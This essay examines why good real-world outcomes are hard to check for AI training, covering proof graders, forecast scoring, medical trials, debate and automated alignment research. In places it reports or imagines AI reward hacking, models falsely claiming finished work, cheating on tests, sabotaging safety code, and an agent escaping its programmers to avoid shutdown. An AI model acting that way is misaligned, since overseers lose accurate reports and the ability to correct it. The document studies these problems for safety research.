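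The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark, using examples of the first grader's comments that experts had scored. The first grader's reward became its score for an accurate mark multiplied by the second grader's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to 0 even when the mark was right. The average quality of the first grader's comments, as scored by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks. This measure would not show any faults that both graders miss.

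The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. When DeepSeek simply asked it to do this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find errors. Its training reward was therefore

reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model calls it correct.

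As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek then had the grader examine each proof many times and the second grader vote on whether each reported fault was real. Proofs with confirmed faults got the lowest confirmed mark, and proofs with none got 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic marks entirely replaced new human ones. DeepSeek reports that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

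In the final tests, the model used the grader to search for proofs. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem, and the grader examined each proof 64 times, making 4,096 examinations per problem before any revision. The model then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 examinations. Mathematicians marked the results.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
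|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. Because people marked the final proofs, these results are much stronger evidence than the team's internal comparisons, which used its own grader.

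Passing 64 examinations is a demanding test if the grader misses errors at random. If it has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an error each time, the error will survive all 64 only about once in 850 cases. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of error that the grader never detects, just as it doesn't help with a weak test suite. The experts' marks suggest that such errors were not a serious problem on competition mathematics. Research mathematics, with longer arguments and fewer familiar patterns, would be a harder test.

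DeepSeek built a verifier, starting from proofs marked by experts, and then used more computation to extend it to proofs that no expert had marked. This supports the claim that general methods need good checking, but it also shows that learning can produce some of that checking. Mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid, which helped. People who mark political essays would agree less, so a grader trained on their marks would have a less definite standard to learn.

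### Forecasts that events settle

A forecast of an election or a central bank's decision can be scored against what eventually happens, so nobody has to judge it. People still have to write the question and define each possible outcome in advance. After that, the main difficulty is waiting for the result, which can take weeks or months.

Training can avoid most of the delay by using events that have already happened. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched only news articles published before the forecast date, then gave a probability for each possible outcome. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) raise the risk that a model trained on past questions has already learned the answers in pretraining. All the *AlphaBet* events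 settled after GLM-4.5-Air's release, so it could not have learned their outcomes this way.

The reward was the negative of the *Brier score*, a penalty for the distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = Σ<sub>k</sub> (p<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>)²

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability given to outcome *k*, and y<sub>k</sub> is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives three candidates chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the first wins, the score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. If the second wins, it is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86. Like next-token loss, this is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimates.

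The model forecast most events on several dates, which turned 1,028 outcomes into 3,965 training tasks. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event improved it only to 0.668, so using each outcome several times helped make up for the shortage of settled events. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without this training, scored 0.624 at its higher setting.

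The trained model still predicted less accurately than the crowd. The probability it gave the actual outcome was, on geometric average, about two thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

To test what the model had learned, the team also gave the original and trained versions the same articles to read. The trained version scored about 0.06 better. When other models read articles the trained version had found, they scored only 0.01 to 0.02 better than with articles the original had found. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities rather than from finding better evidence. The trained version scored 0.035 better even without articles.

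Brier scores are hard to compare between studies. For yes-or-no questions, the version in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 to someone who always answers 50 per cent, while the formula above gives 0.5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions, since a forecaster with little skill can get a low (good) score on a set full of rare events. An improvement of 0.105 is even harder to compare with a gain on a mathematics exam.

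### When training distorts a good score

A model trained on a reliable score can still make bad forecasts if the training method distorts the score. Ye and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary group-relative training does, can change the probability the model learns to output.

Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around that figure. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary about four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, which cuts the influence of the failures to a quarter of what it should be. For large groups, training then pushes the forecast towards

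0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 0.94

A model that started with the right answer would become overconfident. *AlphaBet* leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which in the experiments made the model's probabilities steadily worse but barely changed the accuracy of its top choice. A developer who measured only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared training with five proper scoring rules, using the same model and data, on questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead. All five rules reward honest probabilities in theory, but the trained models differed. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave probabilities that best matched how often events happened.

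### AI and human forecasters

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that people still forecast better than AI and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap had almost closed by the end of the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between Metaculus's professionals and a team that combines the best AI forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

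| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94 per cent of the time. Results vary so much between questions that the contest could miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

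Other contests had similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

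Much of this progress seems to have come from general training, as it did with persuasion, and most of it did not come from training on settled events. The winning systems are mostly general language models with added software for finding and combining evidence, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind them. Forecasting startups still use past events to test changes to their systems, so known outcomes help them choose what works.

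The check is also weaker for the forecasts that would help most in choosing a policy, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. If the city never cuts the budget, the forecast can't be checked, and if it does, crime may change for some other reason. Astral Codex Ten reports that in an earlier test AI systems did much worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones, and that experts still considered AI worse at them than the best human forecasters. Even when a forecast can be checked, the score measures only its accuracy, so a correct forecast of a famine scores as high as a correct forecast of a good harvest.

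## Why good outcomes in the world are hard to check

A forecast can be scored once the event happens, but judging whether a treatment, a law or a product did any good requires working out what it caused and then deciding whether the result was an improvement.

### What gets in the way

Delay is the simplest obstacle. A new diet, to use Wei's example, takes seconds to propose but years to test, and some problems take even longer to appear. A reader's comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) lists hydrogenated vegetable oil among inventions whose faults were discovered only after they went on sale, in some cases decades later. A researcher who waited ten years for each result would get about four rounds of feedback in a career.

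Even when the results arrive, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a city has 200 road junctions with the same underlying risk, averaging five crashes a year each. By chance alone, the worst 20 in any one year will have about nine each. If the city puts speed cameras at those 20, crashes there will probably fall to about five each the next year, even if the cameras do nothing. To measure the cameras' effect, the city could put them at ten of the 20, chosen at random, and compare crashes there with crashes at the other ten. A government that reforms its only pension system can't make this comparison because it has no second system to leave unchanged.

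A check can also measure one thing correctly and miss harm elsewhere. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once debated portable air conditioners with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences. A unit with a single hose blows hot air out of a window, and warm outdoor air seeps into the house to replace it, but someone standing in front of the unit notices only the cold air.

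People may also disagree about what counts as good. If a dam would power two million homes and flood a valley where 10,000 people live, the engineers and the residents could accept every figure and still disagree about whether to build it.

Some projects happen only once. Wentworth imagines a company whose 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product. The product fails at launch, and the worker who built one connector can't tell whether the connector was to blame. If each worker had a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake, the launch would fail about 63 per cent of the time. A failure would raise the chance that this worker had made one only from 1 to 1.6 per cent. A single lost game of Go is about as uninformative, but a Go program can play millions more.

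Other trials do irreversible damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research has no safe way to correct its mistakes. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it. By contrast, physicists in the 19th century widely believed in an ether that carried light, and later experiments corrected them without hurting anyone.

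Finally, human reviewers miss some errors, and training on their judgments can make the remaining errors harder for them to catch. Suppose an AI research assistant makes 100 errors that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time and 100 that they catch 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers will catch half of them. If training then removes every error they caught, 10 of the easier errors and 90 of the harder ones remain, and the same reviewers would catch only about 18 per cent of these. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen when developers train AI systems on human approval. They also cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively attributes this kind of behaviour mainly to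 poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

### What a trial costs

A randomised trial solves the problem of the missing comparison, but it can take an enormous number of people. Suppose 10.0 per cent of patients with some illness die within a year, and a new treatment would reduce this to 9.5 per cent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

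where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these death rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0860) / 0.000025 ≈ 55,000

The trial therefore needs about 110,000 people. Roughly 5,500 people would die in the untreated group, and about 275 fewer in the treated group. The groups have to be this large because chance alone typically produces a difference of about 100 deaths between them.

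| Death rate with the treatment, down from 10% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 9% | 13,500 |
| 9.5% | 55,000 |
| 9.75% | 224,000 |

Halving a treatment's effect roughly quadruples the number of people a trial needs to detect it. A program, by contrast, can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem in well under a second. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question so that training could compare them. Comparing 16 treatments with one untreated group, with about 55,000 people in each group, would take about 940,000 people. A separate group of that size for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would require about 35 times the world's population.

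The trial is also a less reliable verifier than an answer key. It misses one effective treatment in five, and about 2.5 per cent of useless treatments will appear to help. If one candidate in 100 works, only about a quarter of those that pass the trial will be effective. A second trial to eliminate most of the ineffective ones would need another 110,000 people.

### The CAST heart trial

Because real outcomes are expensive to measure, researchers often measure something quicker. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, plausibly because an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the beats, and doctors could check this effect with a portable heart monitor. Fewer extra beats therefore became a proxy for a lower risk of death, although *Preliminary report*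 (1989), the first publication from the trial that tested this idea, noted that nobody knew whether treatment reduced the risk.

That trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began in 1987. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the easy check. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final figures for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, after an average of ten months.

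| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flecainide or encainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Although the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, two thirds of the deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989 and went on to test a third. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, that trial also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug.

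The number of extra beats did predict death in untreated patients. A likely reason is that a badly damaged heart produces more of them and is also more likely to fail. Suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage, and these drugs can cause dangerous rhythms of their own. A measure can therefore predict an outcome well until people start changing it directly.

An individual doctor would have struggled to notice the harm. At the trial's rates, about four of 50 patients on the drugs would die within ten months, compared with about two of 50 without them, and a doctor sees only one of those numbers. The trial could detect the difference in death rates because it was so large that about 370 people per group would have been enough for 80 per cent power, far fewer than the 55,000 needed to detect the small benefit above.

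Philosophers of medicine disagree about the wider lesson of CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* contrasts Jeremy Howick's view that CAST shows trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms with Bennett Holman's view that the main problem was the influence of drug companies. The trial's result also covers only the kinds of patients it studied, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for later applying it to people with other heart conditions.

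### Is checking easier than producing?

People could hand much more work to AI if checking the results took less effort than doing the work. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that checking is usually easier, including in alignment research. One of Leike's examples is NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Leike also gives everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and buyers who can compare smartphones they could never build.

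His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 in total. When the conference sent some papers to two separate committees, the two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the ether.

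Leike accepts that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, so many worthless ones stay on the market. He also thinks checking may be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive, or when a reviewer can't safely run code to see what it does.

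Wentworth had offered a purer counterexample in 2022. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because knowing would settle a problem mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Wentworth concluded that the slogan about checking applies only to problems already known to be easy to check, which makes it much less impressive.

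Some readers objected that people need to check only the program in front of them. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that isn't obviously suitable and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth replied that a dishonest supplier would look for programs that seem obviously suitable but aren't. One critic answered that once somebody points out such a trick, other people can usually confirm it. Wentworth doubted that this proved much, since people would mostly fail to notice tricks that were too hard to confirm. The critic suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, in fields such as software security, where carrying out the attack shows whether the flaw is real. That would be a useful test because it measures how hard checking is without relying on the checker's opinion.

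In his 2024 essay, Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to whether checking is generally easy. He took Christiano to believe that it is, which would make it reasonable to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks that most of the things in his house have faults he would gladly have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for when he bought them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to overlook important faults in the same way. A commenter called this account of Christiano's views inaccurate, and accused Wentworth of sliding from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth denied this, and said that a single hard-to-check property is enough to rule out delegating alignment work on an AI system if people's survival depends on that property.

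The best reply in the comments distinguishes the claim that checking is easier than producing from the claim that checking is easy. A fridge may have faults that take days to discover, but discovering them is still much easier than building a better fridge. Wentworth's examples therefore count against the claim that checking is easy, but they do little to refute the claim that it is easier than producing.

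Checking work can be much easier than producing it and still be far too slow to supply a reward for training. The total amount of checking matters more than how it compares with the work of producing. Reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about one eightieth of the work of writing it, but reviewing as many papers as R1-Zero wrote answers during training would take 64 million hours, or about 32,000 years of full-time work.

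### Evaluation helped by AI

Leike proposes having AI do part of the checking. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes a large program. A person would miss many of the bugs, but a second model can point to a suspicious line and an input that makes the program fail, so the person only has to confirm the bug. He would then use the assisted reviewers to train better assistants, and repeat the process for harder tasks.

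Leike proposes testing whether the assistance works by planting errors. Researchers take a real answer, add a subtle flaw, and show reviewers either the original or the altered version. Only some reviewers have an AI assistant, and the researchers compare how often each group finds the flaw. In an earlier experiment on summaries, people with AI-written criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws. A listener warned that an assistant might learn to recognise altered text instead of errors, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

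Confirming every bug an assistant reports doesn't reveal the ones it failed to report. Leike says a core difficulty of his approach is knowing when to trust the assistant. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, his earlier proposal for automating alignment research, objects that selecting the work reviewers like best also selects the work that best fools them.

Dividing a judgement into parts doesn't remove the problem either, because someone still has to combine the results. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all miss the fault when it is false, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to handle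 such shared errors, and expect the problem to get worse when the researchers are AIs that share weights and training data.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall but reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on them. He described current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

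When people can't judge a result, they can sometimes judge how someone arrived at it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who can't follow the physics can still look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. This is useful when similar methods have produced good results before, but someone must have been able to check those results.

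### What will happen, and whether it is good

An outcome can be hard to judge because it is hard to find out what will happen, or because it is hard to decide whether that would be good. In CAST, only finding out was hard, because everyone agreed that fewer deaths would be better. With the dam, people could know exactly what would happen and still find it hard to decide whether it was good.

More data helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second. Suppose one cancer drug gives patients two more years of life with constant nausea, and another gives them a year and a half in comfort. If a year with nausea is worth a fraction *w* of a comfortable year, the first drug is better when 2*w* is greater than 1.5, which means *w* is above 0.75. A bigger trial would measure survival times more precisely, but it wouldn't show what *w* should be. Researchers could ask patients, but they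 would probably get different answers. They would then have to decide whether to use the average or let each patient choose, and that decision also depends on what they consider good.

A person may not know which outcome is best even for themselves. Wentworth says he couldn't specify which fridge is best by his own long-term values, even if he could consult a perfect simulation of himself, because those values differ from both what he says he wants and what he chooses. One reader replied that more computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has written down what would make an answer right, which a computer would need in order to calculate one.

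Some disagreements that seem to be about values are about facts. Two economists who both want to raise the incomes of the poor may disagree about a minimum wage because they expect different numbers of job losses, and better evidence could settle their disagreement. It would not settle one between economists who expect the same job losses but disagree about whether higher pay for most workers outweighs those losses.

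The human comparisons used to train a reward model reflect both what people expect to happen and what they value. If someone prefers one plan for a clinic to another, they may expect it to cure more patients, or they may care more about short waiting times. The choice alone doesn't show which. A reward model trained on more comparisons would predict such choices better, but it would also reproduce any mistakes that most people make about what the plans would do.

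Leike wants machines to do the intellectual work of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. Forecasting systems trained on real events might do some of that work by predicting the results of each plan, which people could then compare. People would still depend on the system to report every result they cared about, including those they hadn't thought to ask about.

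## What follows for powerful search aimed at good outcomes

If good outcomes are hard to check, a powerful search for them may be dangerous as well as wasteful. The argument for this has four premises:

1. General methods can find complex solutions that nobody specified in detail.
2. They need a score to choose among candidate solutions.
3. For good outcomes in the world, the available scores are proxies.
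4. Stronger search finds more of the cases where a proxy and the real aim part.

A strong enough search for good outcomes will tend to find something that scores well but is bad, and more computation will make this more likely. If one plan in a million is harmful but gets a top score, a search through 1,000 plans will probably miss such plans, but a search through ten million will almost certainly find one.

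Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, though Brooks and Rogers dispute how much human knowledge such solutions depend on. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) in effect challenge the third, because they think rewards based on measured consequences and adjusted by users can be good enough. Leike and others working on AI-assisted evaluation hope to weaken the same premise by improving the judges. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner (2022) accepts that a search for high scores would exploit almost any score, but he denies that training has to produce a system that searches for high scores. He therefore rejects a common reading of the second premise, that the score has to express the goal.

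The fourth premise describes a tendency that is stronger in some cases than in others. Gao's experiments with reward models support it, but Zhang found that leaky tests barely harmed a small model.

### Slower progress, or ability without direction

The argument also assumes that the system is good at search in domains where its score is bad. On one reading of the evidence, it won't be, because missing verifiers will mainly slow AI down in open-ended work. A system without a good score for running schools would then be bad at running them, and too weak to find the clever plan that fools everyone. The two research papers by AI agents that reviewers rejected fit this reading, as does Leike's report of little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

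On the other reading, systems learn to plan, program and argue where checking is easy, and these abilities carry over to everything else, but their objectives don't improve along with them. Turner gives a reason to expect this in a footnote. A system keeps encountering evidence that corrects its mistakes about how the world works, but this evidence may not correct its values once they have set. For example, a system that wrongly believes a bridge will hold sees the bridge fall, but one that wants the wrong thing and gets it sees nothing surprising.

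The persuasion results support the first half of this reading, since commercial models beat elite debaters without any known training on persuasion scores. Evidence for the second half comes from the Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety code. Anthropic also summarises a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

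None of this evidence shows ability and a bad objective together on a task without an easy check. The persuasion study shows ability on such a task but not a bad objective, and the sabotage appeared in programming, where checks exist. Better evidence would come from following successive models on one long task that has no verifier. If their ability rose from version to version but independent judges found them no more likely to do what people wanted, the second reading would look right. If their ability stalled too, the first reading would look right instead.

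Both readings could also be true of the same system, which might be poor at choosing research questions and very good at breaking into computers.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. The rewards would come from quantities that already exist in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use and health measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. A neural network would choose and weight the measurements, and it would be adjusted based on how satisfied users said they were, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

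The proposal has an advantage over a reward model trained on people's first impressions, because a measured result can show that an unfamiliar plan worked. The proposal also lets users correct a reward that goes wrong. In a podcast interview, Silver discussed the well-known example of a system that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He said a system that detected people's distress would change its reward long before that, though he didn't claim to have the answers.

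According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the start of this era from AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system. However, AlphaProof learned by working with a formal proof checker, an unusually good way of scoring results that has no equivalent for fitness.

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that an agent could raise a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and their hours of sleep by drugging them. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding user satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because a powerful agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

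Byrnes also considers whether adjusting the weights would help. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × steps + 0.3 × sleep + 0.2 × heart health, with each measurement on the same scale, and the user complains about the paint shaker. The system lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep, which makes sedatives more attractive. Using 100 measurements would give the system far more combinations of weights to choose from, which Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination is dangerous when a powerful agent optimizes for it, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

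A defender could answer that the agent will still be weak when it first tries such tricks, so the user will notice the paint shaker, training will penalise it, and the agent may learn not to deceive people at all. Byrnes agrees that such trial and error works today and expects it to keep producing impressive, profitable agents for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers would switch it off and can plan around them. Such an agent chooses plans by its own learned estimate of their value and gets the actual reward only after carrying them out, so the correction would come too late if the plan was to copy itself to a computer outside the programmers' control.

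The disagreement is largely about whether an agent that learned honesty while weak will stay honest once it could benefit from dishonesty. No experiment on a weak agent can settle that directly. One could make the reward short-term, such as fitness over the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to seize control. But as Byrnes says, this gives up the long-term planning that made these agents attractive.

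Byrnes is pessimistic specifically about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks people can take the apparent kindness of today's language models more or less at face value, because pretraining on human text gives them human habits. However, he sees signs that reinforcement learning is eroding these habits. He also believes that a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that the people building these reinforcement-learning agents are hardly looking for one.

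### Turner's case against robust grading

Silver and Sutton would need what Turner calls *robust grading*, a score that stays correct for every plan a clever agent might consider. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any score for a real-world task will give some inputs high marks for the wrong reasons. Unlike Byrnes, he concludes that people should stop trying to build a robust one.

Turner's example is an AI that makes diamonds. The AI has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring if its goal is to find plans that score well as diamond plans, but not if its goal is to make diamonds, because fooling the scorer doesn't produce any. Turner thinks that alignment researchers have often aimed for an AI that seeks high scores and then worried about how to stop it from cheating.

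Turner argues that training need not produce that kind. A reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the rewarded action. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the behaviour they ultimately want. His main evidence is that human brains contain reward circuits, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the output of those circuits. Turner also cites a 1986 case report of a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode. She did so for whole days and neglected her family, which suggests that maximising that output would be a terrible goal.

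The Anthropic cheating experiment gives this view some support. Giving the model permission to cheat reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere, even though the faulty tests still rewarded cheating. What the model learned therefore depended on more than the score.

The best objection is in Turner's own essay. He imagines an AI that solves mazes with a gold coin at the end, while a person watches and presses a reward button when the AI reaches the coin. If the AI comes to value gold coins, it doesn't matter that a fake video could fool the watcher. But the same rewards would also fit an AI that values any metal disc. In a dialogue Turner wrote, a character representing the researcher Evan Hubinger answers that in practice one would need more rewards, to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. Those extra rewards have to be correct, so good checking is still needed.

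Turner still wants good rewards in early and middle training, while people can supervise the system, but only for what the system actually does. This is a much weaker requirement than a score that is right about every conceivable plan.

A second difficulty is that nobody can yet predict which values a given series of rewards will produce. Turner calls this the central problem and offers no solution. Even if training worked, somebody would have to verify that it had. An AI that valued having the reward button pressed might behave exactly like one that valued gold coins until it could reach the button, so telling them apart is another evaluation without an answer key.

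Turner accepts rewarding wins in chess and leaving the rest to training, because a program can determine who won. He objects to treating every other goal as if it could be scored the same way.

### Debate and weaker supervisors

Another response is to keep human judgement as the score but help people judge better. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

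Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. These are large gains, but the judges lacked only information, so the results may not carry over to judges who have all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

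In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and the system it oversees, and rated the players much as chess federations do. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher, a lead that would give a chess player about 91 per cent of the points. The estimates allowed for intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three games, one of which was finding a hidden flaw in code.

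AI systems can also search for better methods of oversight, which is the subject of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong one would get 80 per cent, a method that recovers 23 per cent of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6 per cent, and one that recovers 97 per cent brings it to 79.4.

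Human researchers reached 23 per cent on an alignment task in seven days, according to Jengar (2026) in the news report *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Calculating this score requires the correct answers, which the experiment hides from the strong model during training but not from the people measuring the result. When a system surpasses everyone who could check its answers, nobody can tell a method that recovers 97 per cent of the gap from one that recovers 23 per cent. The methods might still work in that case, but concluding that they do would mean extrapolating from the experiment.

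### Ten failures that already had tests

In August 2026 a team working with Anthropic used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and reward hacking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and five worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, the agents trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

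For every failure there were three to five tests, and for each test the program calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would give 0.43. If any test showed no improvement, the overall score was 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that a further test existed.

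On that hidden test, the top method beat the original model on all ten failures. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the open-ended conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not generalise, as the fourth premise predicts for a single proxy. But the main result shows that several imperfect proxies with different weaknesses can guide a search of this strength quite well.

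Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The researchers were 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Across the seven failures they worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy results. The agents' lead may be due as much to having a score to work against as to being better at research.

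Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought that version to 65 per cent on a Petri-based score, close to the 72 per cent of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the hidden tests because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that was used to measure the result.

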